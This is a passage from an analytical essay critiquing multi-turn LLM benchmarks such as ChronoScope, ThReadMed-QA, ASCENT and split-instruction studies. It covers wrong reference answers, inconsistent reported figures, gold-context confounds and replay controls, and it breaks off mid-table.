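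Under gold context, final-turn accuracy is higher than turn accuracy for every model (0.387 against 0.306 for Qwen), probably because the last question in many of the longer chains is easier. Atri and colleagues interpret the difference as recovery, and suggest that models can find the right period again by the end of a conversation despite earlier errors. But the gold history never contains those errors, so the model has nothing to recover from. Easier last questions probably also explain why final-turn accuracy rises with chain length (from 0.481 at two turns to 0.572 at five for Qwen), which Atri and colleagues attribute to repeated exposure to the period. Two-turn chains come mostly from the carryover and switch families, while five-turn chains come mostly from the interval and counting families.

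### Reference answers that are wrong

A model can also lose marks because the reference answer is wrong or isn't the only right one. Half of the ten example chains that Atri and colleagues print have this problem.

In one chain, the reference answer to which administrative entity contained Borok in 2022 is Vereteysky rural settlement, and the reference answer to which country Borok was then in is Ukraine. Vereteysky is in Russia's Yaroslavl Oblast, so a model that correctly follows the gold history and answers "Russia" is marked wrong. Borok is a common place name, and the program seems to have combined two places. In another chain, a place called Knatten is in Indre Fosen in 2018 and in Holmestrand in 2020. These Norwegian municipalities are hundreds of kilometres apart, so a boundary change can't explain the move. The program was meant to avoid such mix-ups by using Wikidata's identifiers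 instead of names.

In a third chain, the question is which party Carlo Graaff belonged to in 2022, and the expected answer is the Nazi Party. Graaff, a West German politician of the Free Democrats, died in 1975. The error probably comes from the rule that a fact with no end date is still valid, which would extend his Nazi Party membership past the end of the party and his own death.

The chain about the Yemen Football Association shows the effect of keeping only one value per property. Its questions cover which organization the association belonged to in 1978, 1980, 2009 and 2016, and each has a different expected answer. But these are only the years in which the association joined each organization. It joined the Asian Football Confederation in 1980 and was still a member after joining a regional federation in 2009, so a model that answers "Asian Football Confederation" for 2009 is right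 but gets no credit. The association also joined FIFA in 1980, so "FIFA" would be another correct answer that the scorer rejects.

The follow-up question in the chain about Jaakko Astola is difficult because of the pronoun "it". After the reply "Research Council of Finland", most readers would take "it" to mean the council. But the reference answer is Academia Europaea, an academy of individual scholars, so the question must be about Astola himself.

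Ten examples are too few to estimate how common these faults are in 1.47 million chains. These faults do put some limit on what any model could score, and the errors they cause have nothing to do with scope or knowledge. Rephrasing the questions wouldn't reveal these errors, because the rephrased chains keep the same reference answers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, which also draws on Wikidata, avoids the multiple-answer problem by using only roles such as head coach or head of government, and only years in which one person held the role throughout. That leaves 3,511 questions, each with a single correct answer.

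### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the reported scores contradict each other, which affects how much the comparison between gold-context and self-conditioned evaluation can support. The simplest mismatch is in the drift rates under gold context, which Atri and colleagues put at about 0.02 to 0.08, although their results go up to 0.226, for ChatGPT-3.5. The stated range fits the six open-weight models exactly, so it probably describes only those. They also call drift the dominant error, but Qwen-2.5-7B has a drift rate of 0.042 and gets about 69% of all turns wrong, so drift can account for only a small part of its mistakes. Even for ChatGPT-3.5, drift would account for about a third of mistakes, if accuracy on the eligible turns is similar to accuracy overall.

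The accuracy scores by chain length are harder to reconcile with the overall scores. With its own replies in the history, GPT-4 has a final-turn accuracy of 0.352 on two-turn chains, 0.321 on three-turn chains and lower still on longer ones, but 0.353 overall. The overall figure could be that high only if nearly all the chains had two turns. The first turn isn't scored, so a model completes a two-turn chain by getting the last turn right. Strict chain accuracy should then also be close to 0.35, but the reported value is 0.015.

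Qwen-2.5-7B has the opposite problem under gold context. Its overall final-turn accuracy, 0.387, is lower than its accuracy at every length from two turns (0.481) to six (0.515). There are too few chains of seven or more turns to explain this. Only temporal narratives are that long, and at least half of the 30,335 narratives have three turns or fewer, so at most about 15,000 of the 100,000 chains in Qwen's run could have had seven or more. Even if Qwen had got all of those wrong, its overall score would be at least 0.41. For five of the six open-weight models, the overall gold score is below the scores at all lengths from two to six turns. For all six, the overall self-conditioned score is above the scores at all those lengths.

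A separate breakdown by length for Qwen gives a final-turn accuracy of 0.19 on two-turn chains under gold context, while the main breakdown gives 0.481. It also lists a turn accuracy of 0.18 for the same chains, though the two measures should be identical because only one turn is scored. These differences don't look like rounding, and most likely the tables come from different runs or different samples of chains.

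Differences between samples also make the gold-self gap unreliable. Qwen's gold-context and questions-only scores come from 100,000 chains, and its self-conditioned scores from 20,000. The smaller run seems to have contained a different mix of questions. Qwen got more turns right with its own replies than with no history (0.188 against 0.125), but completed fewer chains (0.2% against 1.7%). All six open-weight models show this pattern. Longer chains in the self-conditioned sample would produce it, because they are harder to complete. If Qwen really got 25.5% of two-turn chains right with its own replies, two-turn chains made up less than 1% of that sample.

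A changed mix of chains would also explain why drift moves in opposite directions. For GPT-4, Gemini and ChatGPT-3.5, drift is higher with the model's own replies than with gold ones, as one would expect if errors in the history make a model more likely to lose track of the period in question. For the open-weight models, drift is lower with their own replies (0.002 to 0.013) than with gold ones (0.022 to 0.084). Interval and counting chains, which have four or five turns, produce almost no drift even under gold context, so a sample made up largely of these would have low drift and few completed chains whatever the history contained. Poor answers could also lower drift, since a reply that names nothing recognisable can't match today's answer.

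The proprietary models' drift is also odd because GPT-4 gave today's answer on 29% of the eligible turns even with no conversation history. Without that history, a question such as "Where did they work?" doesn't identify the person. GPT-4 could have answered if the follow-up named its subject, but in the ten published examples, only the two cross-entity chains have such a follow-up.

The proprietary models may have received different chains altogether, judging by the rephrasing test, in which all nine models should have had the same 10,000. With the original wording and gold context, the number of chains each open-weight model completed was 71% to 77% of the number of final turns it answered correctly, which suggests mostly two-turn chains. For the proprietary models the figure was 9% to 12%, which suggests mostly longer ones. If the chains did differ, these results can't show whether stronger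 models drift more. There is no such trend among the open-weight models. For example, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, drifts about as much under gold context (0.081) as Mistral-7B (0.084).

Atri and colleagues also conclude that strict chain accuracy collapses in self-conditioned runs because one lapse ruins the rest of the conversation. The different samples undermine that conclusion too, and strict accuracy doesn't depend on what happens after the first lapse.

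The claim about oracle supervision holds as literally stated. Models sometimes gave today's answer despite a correct history and an instruction to keep to the period, so a correct history does not guarantee a correct answer. The three conditions also rank in the same order on turn accuracy for every model, though the size of the differences is uncertain. It is unclear whether the models had learned the past answers and failed to use them.

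### Asking again with the year restated

Settling that question requires one more condition, in which the history stays the same and the follow-up repeats the year. A version with no history would help to interpret the result. For the question about the deputy prime minister, the three versions would be:

| Version | History | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Year implied | Gold | Who was the deputy prime minister? |
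| Year restated | Gold | Who was the deputy prime minister in 2012? |
| Standalone | None | Who was the deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2012? |

If a model answers the restated version correctly but the implied version wrongly, it can produce the answer but failed to carry the year over. If it also fails the restated version but passes the standalone one, something in the conversation history caused the error, such as an earlier answer that the model repeated. If it fails all three, the model probably hasn't learned the fact, or the reference answer is wrong.

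Let $G$ be accuracy with the year implied and $R$ accuracy on the same items with the year restated. The total loss under gold context then splits into

$$1 - G = (1 - R) + (R - G),$$

where $R - G$ is the net loss from leaving the year out. For GPT-4, the total is $1 - 0.441 = 0.559$. If restating the year raised its accuracy only to 0.50, the unstated year would account for 0.059 of that, and nearly all the failures would have other causes. If accuracy rose to 0.90, it would account for 0.459, and Atri and colleagues would be right about most of the failures. Nothing they report narrows this range much.

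A rough version of this check wouldn't need a new run. The first question of every chain states the year and names the subject, and in the self-conditioned condition the models answered it themselves. These answers don't count towards the reported scores, but their accuracy would show how often the models can give a dated fact of this kind when asked for it directly. That accuracy may be low, since Atri and colleagues dropped several other models, including Phi-4, from the main results for often failing on the first turn.

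Other researchers have already used the methods needed for a better test. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies only dated facts that a model gives correctly when the prompt states the year, and it accepts alternative names for the correct answer. Two of its four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also in Atri and colleagues' study, so models of this size can give enough dated facts correctly for such a filter to work. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) changed the year in individual questions by removing it, moving it within the sentence or replacing it with a relative expression. Making the same changes to the follow-up questions in a conversation would provide the comparison that ChronoScope lacks.

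The test would also need newer models. The most recent of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025, and by late 2026 all nine are well behind the best available, so their scores don't show how often current models fail. The prompt asked for only the answer and the testers capped its length, so most of the models had no room to note the question's year before answering. Thinking before each reply protected Qwen3 from wrong totals in the running sum. It might well help a model keep to an unstated year too, but it can't supply an employer from 2005 that the model never learned.

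## Patient questions: physicians' answers in the history lower some models' scores

In *ThReadMed-QA* (March 2026), Monica Munnangi and Saiph Savage replaced models' earlier answers to patients with correct ones from physicians, and the scores of three of the five models fell. By contrast, every model that Atri and colleagues tested did better when the earlier replies in its history were correct. Munnangi and Savage conclude that models do worse later in a conversation mainly because follow-up questions are harder. Their scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit if physicians' short replies were a poor basis for a model to continue from.

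### Patients, physicians and a three-point scale

The questions come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients describe a problem and health professionals reply, after moderators have checked their credentials. Munnangi and Savage started from about 1.8 million posts. They kept the threads in which a patient wrote at least two follow-ups and a verified professional answered every message. That left 2,437 threads with 8,204 question-answer pairs, of which they used 238 threads with 948 questions to test five models. The models received no special instructions, and each continued from its own earlier replies. (The paper calls all the professionals physicians, though the page for the *ThReadMed-QA* data also lists nurses and physician assistants.)

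GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and gave it one of three scores:

- 1 if the explanation, next steps, warnings and urgency all matched the physician's and the reply contained no factual errors
- 0.5 if the reply was relevant but had exactly one fault, such as a missing warning or advice too general to act on
- 0 if the reply missed the question, contained a harmful error or was dangerously wrong about the urgency

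A reply with two minor faults fits none of these descriptions, so GPT-4o had to decide for itself.

The published scores are averages multiplied by 100. GPT-5 scored 65.0 overall, with 41.2% of its replies correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong. Its score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. The other three models' scores fell by 7 to 9 points. All 238 conversations have at least three questions, so these drops don't come from easy conversations ending early.

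### Wrong answers that follow wrong answers

Munnangi and Savage also found that wrong answers tend to come in a row. Their error propagation rate is the chance of a wrong answer at the turn after a wrong answer. With $s_t$ for the score at turn $t$,

$$\text{EPR} = P(s_{t+1}=0 \mid s_t=0).$$

For GPT-5, the rate is 38.6%, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct answer, a ratio of 6.1. The other models' ratios range from 1.9 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 4.2 (GPT-4o). Munnangi and Savage take this to mean that one failure leads to others.

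Hard conversations can produce the same figures without any error causing another. Imagine a model that can't see its earlier replies at all. A fifth of its conversations are hard, and in these each reply has a 45% chance of being wrong and a 15% chance of being correct. In the easy ones, the chances are 3% and 48%. The remaining replies are partially correct. Among 10,000 pairs of consecutive replies, one would expect:

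| | Hard conversations | Easy conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| First reply wrong | 900 | 240 | 1,140 |
| First reply wrong, next one wrong too | 405 | 7 | 412 |
| First reply correct | 300 | 3,840 | 4,140 |
| First reply correct, next one wrong | 135 | 115 | 250 |

The error propagation rate is 412 out of 1,140, or 36%, and the rate after a correct answer is 250 out of 4,140, or 6%. This sixfold difference is almost the same as GPT-5's. The model's overall shares of wrong and correct replies (11.4% and 41.4%) also nearly match GPT-5's. Yet in this example an error has no effect on later replies and only indicates that the conversation is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

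Real cases differ widely in how often models' diagnoses deteriorate. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models gave diagnoses over three rounds. Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 had deteriorated by the third. Many different models did badly on the same two cases of relapsed leukaemia, where 44 of 48 initially correct diagnoses (92%) deteriorated, compared with 43% in the remaining cases. The models mostly kept the right broad disease but failed to add details such as its molecular subtype, which became available only in the third round.

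ThReadMed-QA's gold-context run could show how much of the clustering of wrong answers comes from hard conversations. Munnangi and Savage don't report how often wrong answers came in a row in that run, but they could calculate it from replies they already have.

### The same questions after physicians' replies

For the gold-context run, Munnangi and Savage replaced each model's earlier replies with the physicians' answers and changed nothing else. The table shows the scores at the first and third questions and the average length of each model's replies in the ordinary run. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

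| Model | Words per reply | First question | Third, own replies | Third, physicians' replies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 386 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 227 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 264 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 330 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 323 | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 | −4.4 |

Four of the five changes are statistically significant, though the evidence is weakest for Claude Haiku's gain. Gemini's change is not significant. At the third question, GPT-5 leads Claude Haiku by 11.7 points when the history contains each model's own replies, but trails it by 0.8 points when the history contains the physicians' replies.

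To find out how much of the fall comes from harder questions, Munnangi and Savage split it in two. For GPT-5 the split is

$$\underbrace{75.2-59.0}_{\text{total drop: }16.2} = \underbrace{(75.2-50.0)}_{\text{"question difficulty": }25.2} + \underbrace{(50.0-59.0)}_{\text{"context effect": }-9.0}$$

Dividing 25.2 by 16.2 gives 156%, which the paper reports as the share of the drop that question difficulty explains. The share is 160% for GPT-4o, 164% for Llama, 86% for Claude Haiku and 66% for Gemini.

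The difficulty share is above 100% because the two shares must add up to 100% and the context effect's share is −56%. The context effect is negative because the physicians' replies lowered the score. Any model that does worse with gold context will have a difficulty share above 100%, whatever the reason.

The label on the 25.2 is harder to defend. The figure reflects everything that lowers the score between the first question and the third when physicians' replies are in the history, including any harm from the replies themselves. GPT-5 scored 59.0 on the same questions after its own replies. Munnangi and Savage infer that a model's own replies help it, as a kind of scaffolding, and that the questions are really 25.2 points harder. One could equally infer from the same subtraction that the physicians' replies lowered GPT-5's score by 9 points and that the questions are at most 16.2 points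 harder.

### Whether follow-up questions are harder

Every model scored lower on the third question than on the first, even when its history contained none of its own errors, so something else must cause part of the fall. The obvious explanation is that the third question is harder, but the two questions are also different kinds of message and are scored differently.

A first post usually describes the symptoms and asks what they mean, but a later message may not contain a question. In the sample thread on the *ThReadMed-QA* data page, the patient's second message responds to a reply and the third is a thank-you. That thread isn't in the fully answered set, but Munnangi and Savage describe patients who write "That makes sense" to signal that they are ready for more guidance, and a physician may respond by adding a warning. A model that gives different but sensible advice can lose half a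 mark or more. The difficulty is mainly in guessing what one particular physician chose to say next, rather than in the medicine.

The judging also changes after the first turn, because GPT-4o received the patient's current message, the physician's answer and the model's answer, but none of the earlier conversation. At the third question, GPT-4o may have to assess an answer to "Would that still be safe?" without the message that "that" refers to. It also can't detect that a model gave a warning two messages earlier. Suppose an earlier answer in the history advised a patient with stomach pain to go to hospital if a fever develops, and the patient now asks whether it is all right to wait until Monday. A model that replies "Yes, as long as nothing changes" relies on the earlier warning. If the physician repeated the warning, GPT-4o would probably mark the model's reply as incomplete.

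According to the data page, the dataset that supplies the reference answers "is not a source of clinical ground truth", and votes by forum members influenced which replies remain. Two good physicians would probably agree more about how to answer a fully described first post than about what to add once the patient has said thank you. If so, even a physician scored on agreement with another physician would score lower as the conversation went on. Munnangi and Savage leave checking GPT-4o's scores against physicians' ratings to future work.

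These problems affect the fall from the first question to the third. They don't easily explain why physicians' replies made that fall larger for three models, because both runs used the same questions, references and judge. If anything, gold context should have helped, because it gave the model this physician's view of what was wrong and how worried to be, and the patient had written each follow-up in response to those replies. Any harm from the physicians' replies was therefore probably larger than the net losses in the table.

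### What a model loses with its own replies

The physicians' replies averaged 62 words, so the swap removed between 73% and 84% of the assistant's side of the conversation. It also changed the kind of text. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* describes physicians' first replies as often a series of questions, while chatbots tended to list possible explanations from most to least likely. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found that chatbots' replies on an online forum were more structured and contained more biomedical information, while physicians' replies were more directive and seemed more hurried.

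This could lower a score in two ways. First, a model that has already listed the likely causes and warning signs can draw on that list when the patient asks something narrower. If the history contains a physician's two sentences instead, the model has to work those things out again while the patient's latest message focuses it on a small part of the problem. Second, the short replies may act as examples of how long an answer should be (the demonstration effect). In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), four models' median reply became about 25% shorter when one-sentence summaries replaced the earlier replies. The shorter replies were often as good or better in those ordinary conversations, but full marks on ThReadMed-QA require every important warning and next step that the physician mentioned, so a shorter reply is more likely to miss one.

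The evidence for the length explanation is mixed. GPT-5, which writes the longest replies, lost the most, and Claude Haiku, which writes the shortest, gained. But Gemini writes slightly more than Llama and didn't lose anything. Longer replies also didn't score higher within the ordinary run, where the correlation between length and score was close to zero for GPT-5 and Gemini and slightly negative for GPT-4o. However, those correlations compare replies to different questions, and a model may write more when a question is difficult, which would hide a benefit from length. Counting the words in the gold-context replies would test the explanation directly. If they are as long as the replies in the ordinary run, imitation of short replies can't be the cause, and the loss of detail becomes the better explanation.

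### Two more medical tests

In July 2026 the same two researchers reached a different conclusion from the same threads. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) scored whether a model corrected a patient's false belief. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku did so about 85% of the time at the first question and about 50% within two follow-ups. After replacing the models' own replies with physicians' replies, the researchers attributed much of the decline to error propagation, although the models still failed to correct some false beliefs.

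So the effect of physicians' replies seems to depend on what the test measures. A likely reason is that a physician has often already corrected the false belief by the time it comes up again. Even a one-line correction gives the model most of the information it needs, but a one-line reply helps little when the model must produce a complete set of warnings. If so, the July result overstates how much of the loss comes from the models' errors, since gold context removes those errors but also supplies part of the answer.

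In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a far larger benefit from gold context. They divided cases from American medical licensing questions into steps, such as the patient's account, the physical examination and the laboratory results. At each step, a model names the disorders it suspects. Its F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well its diagnoses match the reference ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.72 when the history contained the reference diagnoses from earlier steps and 0.10 when it contained the model's own. Choi and colleagues conclude that error propagation is a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

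The scores at the first scored step cast doubt on that. No diagnosis comes before it, so the model should receive the same text in both runs, but it scored 0.66 in one and 0.14 in the other. Errors in the history can't explain this gap of 0.52, and the gap over all steps is only slightly larger, at 0.62. The two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the prompt format or the scoring. When Choi and colleagues planted misleading diagnoses in the history instead, o3-mini's score fell by at most 0.05. Its own wrong diagnoses are unlikely to have been more than ten times as harmful.

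Comparing two protocols at the first turn is an easy way to catch an unintended difference between them. ThReadMed-QA does not include this comparison because its gold-context run began at the second question.

### Separating content from wording

The physicians' replies differ from the models' in what they advise and in how they present it. To separate the two, a tester needs histories that change one at a time:

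| History | Medical content from | Length and style from |
|---|---|---|
| Own replies | Model | Model |
| Physicians' replies | Physician | Physician |
| Physicians' advice in the model's wording | Physician | Model |
| Own replies cut to about 62 words | Model | Physician |

Munnangi and Savage ran only the top two. Write $S_{\text{own}}$ and $S_{\text{phys}}$ for those scores and $S_{\text{rew}}$ for the score with the physicians' advice rewritten. Then

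$$S_{\text{phys}} - S_{\text{own}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{rew}} - S_{\text{own}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{phys}} - S_{\text{rew}})}_{\text{length and style}}$$

For GPT-5 the left side is −9.0. If it scored 63 with the rewritten advice, the physicians' content would raise the score by 4 points and their form would lower it by 13. If it scored 48, the content would lower the score by 11 points, and Munnangi and Savage would be right that GPT-5's own replies contain something useful.

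Rewriting 62 words as 386 without adding any medical detail is difficult, so a clinician would have to check the results. The shortened replies in the last row are easier to produce and would show whether GPT-5 loses points when its own advice is shortened. A tester could also use physicians' replies that are as long as the model's and have been checked for accuracy, though these might come from unusual cases.

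Padding the history with neutral text is simpler but tests only the effect of length. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced models' replies with a bare acknowledgement, and also tried repeating it until it was as long as the original reply. The average effect was almost the same (+0.068, compared with +0.069 for the short version), so length made little difference in their tasks. Physicians' short replies might also lack medical detail or fail to give the model an example of a thorough answer, and repeated acknowledgements provide neither.

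The comparison also needs a control for chance, because GPT-5 ran at a setting that makes its replies vary between runs. A second run with its own replies would show how much of the 9-point difference could arise without a change in protocol. Li and colleagues repeated their tests of 60 selected effects twice, at the setting that should make replies vary least, and only 43 effects kept the same direction, or remained absent, in all three runs.

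To test whether the follow-up questions are harder in themselves, one could rewrite each as a single message containing all the facts the patient has given so far, and present it without the earlier replies. GPT-4o would have the full message when scoring the answers. A second physician could answer the same messages and be scored by GPT-4o under the same rules. If the second physician's scores also dropped from the first question to the third, the drop would reflect how far physicians agree more than how well models handle a conversation.

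## Instructions given in pieces: replacing or removing the model's earlier replies

Physicians had already answered every message in ThReadMed-QA, so Munnangi and Savage had correct replies to put in the history. Many conversations have no such replies, because people often start with a vague request and add the details over several messages, and the model may have no correct answer to give until the last detail arrives. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do far worse when a task arrives in pieces than when it arrives in one message. Other researchers have since tried to find out how much of this loss comes from the model's own earlier replies.

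### One problem in one message or in five

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each one into pieces that together carry the same information. In one of their maths problems, a boy called Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Here is the same problem in pieces, slightly reworded:

| Turn | User's message | Answer on the information so far |
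|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | None |
| 2 | The fight is against his sister. | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs per hour. | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 in total. | 3 hours |
| 5 | The trouble is that 2 melt every 15 minutes. | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, which leaves a gain of 12 an hour, and 60 divided by 12 is 5.

The first piece always states the goal, and the others make sense in any order. In most tasks GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction, reveals at most one piece per message, and picks the piece that best fits the model's last reply. Because the pieces don't depend on the model's replies, this design largely avoids the invalid follow-up questions that arose with QuAC.

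Fifteen models attempted about 100 instructions in each of six tasks, ten times in each form. The scoring favours the split form because a model gets credit for its best attempt across all turns, while the one-message form allows only one attempt.

As a control, the researchers also joined the pieces into a bulleted list in a single message. If the cutting and rewording had lost information, models would do badly on the list too. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

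| Task | Original message | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, the joined pieces scored 95.1% as high as the original message. This figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded instructions whose joined version scored less than 80% as high as the original. The filter makes it unlikely that missing information explains the average 39% drop in scores in the split form. That average is of relative drops, with each task weighted equally. In points, GPT-4.1's average fell from 76.2 to 49.0.

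The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Translation, a seventh task tested with two models, showed no loss when the document arrived two sentences at a time. Each new piece of a document only adds to the translation, whereas the detail about melting in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

### Lower ability or more variable results

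With ten runs per instruction, Laban and colleagues could ask whether models had become less able to do the tasks or just more erratic. They define aptitude $A$ as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability $U$ as the distance from the 10th percentile to the 90th:

$$A = P_{90}, \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Their own invented example has ten instructions with ten runs each:

| Result | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
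|---|---|---|---|
| One message: nine instructions always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split: nine solved in six or seven runs out of ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were more like the last row, with aptitude falling by about 16% and unreliability rising by 112%. On the same split instruction, good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average.

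These measures are crude for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With the usual way of computing percentiles, any instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither number. The small loss of aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time, even if their chance of success fell a lot. It does support the researchers' advice that users start a new conversation when one has gone wrong and put everything into the first message.

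Reducing randomness has a limited effect when a message is split. At temperature 0, the setting at which a model's word choices vary least, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with the original message and 29.7 with the split one. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Repeating what the user has said

If models fail because they forget earlier pieces, reminders should help. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In one, each new message repeats all the earlier pieces. In the other, a final message says that the earlier solutions were wrong and lists every piece again.

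| Model | Original | Joined | Split | Split, pieces repeated each turn | Split, recap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

The recap recovers about half of the loss, but it is hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. It also gives the model an extra attempt.

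If the recap went only to conversations that had failed, as its wording implies, GPT-4o then solved 43% of them (17.5 of the remaining 40.9 percentage points). Given the joined pieces with no earlier conversation, GPT-4o failed on only 9.1% of all runs. Even if all those failures fell on the instructions it had failed in conversation, it should have solved at least 78% of those instructions. The earlier conversation must therefore have done some harm that a complete restatement couldn't undo.

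The model's own replies are the most likely cause of the lower scores, since the user's earlier messages contain nothing that the recap contradicts. In the maths and Python tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. That gap could partly reflect differences between the problems models answer early and those they answer late. But even the correct Python functions were 27% longer in split conversations than in the one-message form, which suggests that models were patching their earlier drafts.

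### No single gold reply at an intermediate turn

The direct way to test this suspicion would be to use gold context, which replaces the model's earlier replies with correct ones. But it isn't clear what the correct reply to Jay's fourth message is. Given the information available, the model could reasonably answer "3 hours", ask whether anything else affects the total, or note the figures and wait.

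These replies would also lead to different tests. "3 hours" adds to the history a number that the next message makes wrong. A question about melting hints at the problem before the user mentions it, and "5 hours" gives away the final answer. Much of the score would depend on which reply the tester called gold. Researchers have instead replaced the model's replies with neutral text, removed them, or compared the conversation with the complete instruction.

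### Replaying conversations with neutral replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues ran 627 of the split instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They used the replay described earlier, replacing every reply except the last with the neutral word "Acknowledged" and having the same model write the last one again. All five models still did worse than with the complete instruction, by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1.

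The replacement raised the average score by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. The average was about 0.186 higher with the complete instruction than with the split one, so the replacement recovered roughly a seventh of the loss from splitting.

The replies may have caused more than a seventh of it, because a neutral reply removes useful work along with mistakes. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls but fell by 0.133 on Python functions, probably because a draft program is a good starting point for the next requirement. Four models gained, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

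Models also scored well below their results on the complete instruction, even when the conversation contained none of their own mistakes. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, joining the same kind of pieces into one message lowered scores by only about 5%. The models differ, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of turns exactly, but splitting an instruction across turns seems to lower scores by itself. Kartáč and colleagues found the same with travel problems. The neutral replies could lower scores further, because four replies of "Acknowledged" give the model no example of doing the task.

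The average gain hardly changed when Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies. But this test covered only 264 conversations, and the 95% interval for the difference, −0.039 to 0.035, allows for a length effect larger than the entire 0.027 gain. They also matched length by counting stretches of text between spaces, and the number of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, still differed substantially for Qwen3-14B. The control makes a large length effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

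### Why the user's messages have to stay fixed

Write $U$ for the recorded user messages, $A$ for the model's recorded replies, $N$ for the neutral ones, and $S$ for the score of the final reply. The replay measures

$$S(U, N) - S(U, A).$$

In a live conversation, different replies would have led the user to write different messages, $U'$. The full effect of changing the replies would be

$$S(U', N) - S(U, A).$$

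The simulated user chose and worded each piece in response to what the model had just said. If the model had asked how many snowballs Jay wants and the user had answered "60", then in the replay "60" follows "Acknowledged", and the model has to guess what it refers to. The replay also misses any benefit from a better reply that would have prompted the user to clarify something sooner. Li and colleagues therefore claim a causal effect only for the recorded user messages.

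### Replacing one reply at a time

Replacing earlier replies one at a time can show which ones matter, unlike neutralising the whole history. In a method called Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues replace one reply with "Acknowledged", leave everything before it unchanged, and replay the user's later messages for the model to answer again. They repeat this for each earlier reply. They applied the method to 237 conversations in which the model had done well with the complete instruction and worse with the split one.

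In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. In 48.4% of the 157 pass-or-fail conversations, at least one replacement turned failure into success. Most replacements didn't change the score. Replies near the end mattered no more than those near the beginning, so a rule such as "drop the oldest replies" wouldn't single out the harmful ones.

The shares of conversations with at least one improvement are less impressive than they seem, because each conversation had about six replacements and the model rewrote the rest of the conversation after each one. If rewriting alone rescued a failed conversation 10% of the time, at least one of six attempts would succeed in 47% of cases. The researchers' results didn't always repeat, even at temperature 0.

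They therefore added a control with 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations. For each replacement, they also had the model rewrite the same later replies with the original reply left in place. Replacing the reply scored 0.085 higher on average than keeping it, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. The replacement scored higher in 57 of 219 comparisons, the original scored higher in 35, and the two were equal in 127. Single replies do have an effect, but it is far less one-sided than the main results suggest.

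One reason is the choice of conversations. In the main analysis, only 10.8% of replacements lowered the score, with each conversation weighted equally. But every pass-or-fail conversation in the sample had already failed, so a replacement couldn't lower its score. In the control, where both versions were new, 16% of replacements lowered the score.

Rewriting only the last reply of the same 40 conversations gave a much larger gain. Neutralising the whole history scored 0.358 higher than leaving it unchanged. Splitting the instructions had already lowered the model's performance in these conversations, so the figure doesn't apply to conversations in general, where neutral replies also remove good work.

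### Removing replies from real conversations

Real users change the subject, give feedback and ask unrelated things, none of which happens when a benchmark reveals one instruction bit by bit. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang and colleagues took 350 logged conversations of 5 to 10 turns and had four models answer the user's messages with all or part of the history. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one the model gave when it saw everything. The table shows for how many of the four models the reduced history was no worse, or only slightly worse, by the researchers' criterion:

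| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
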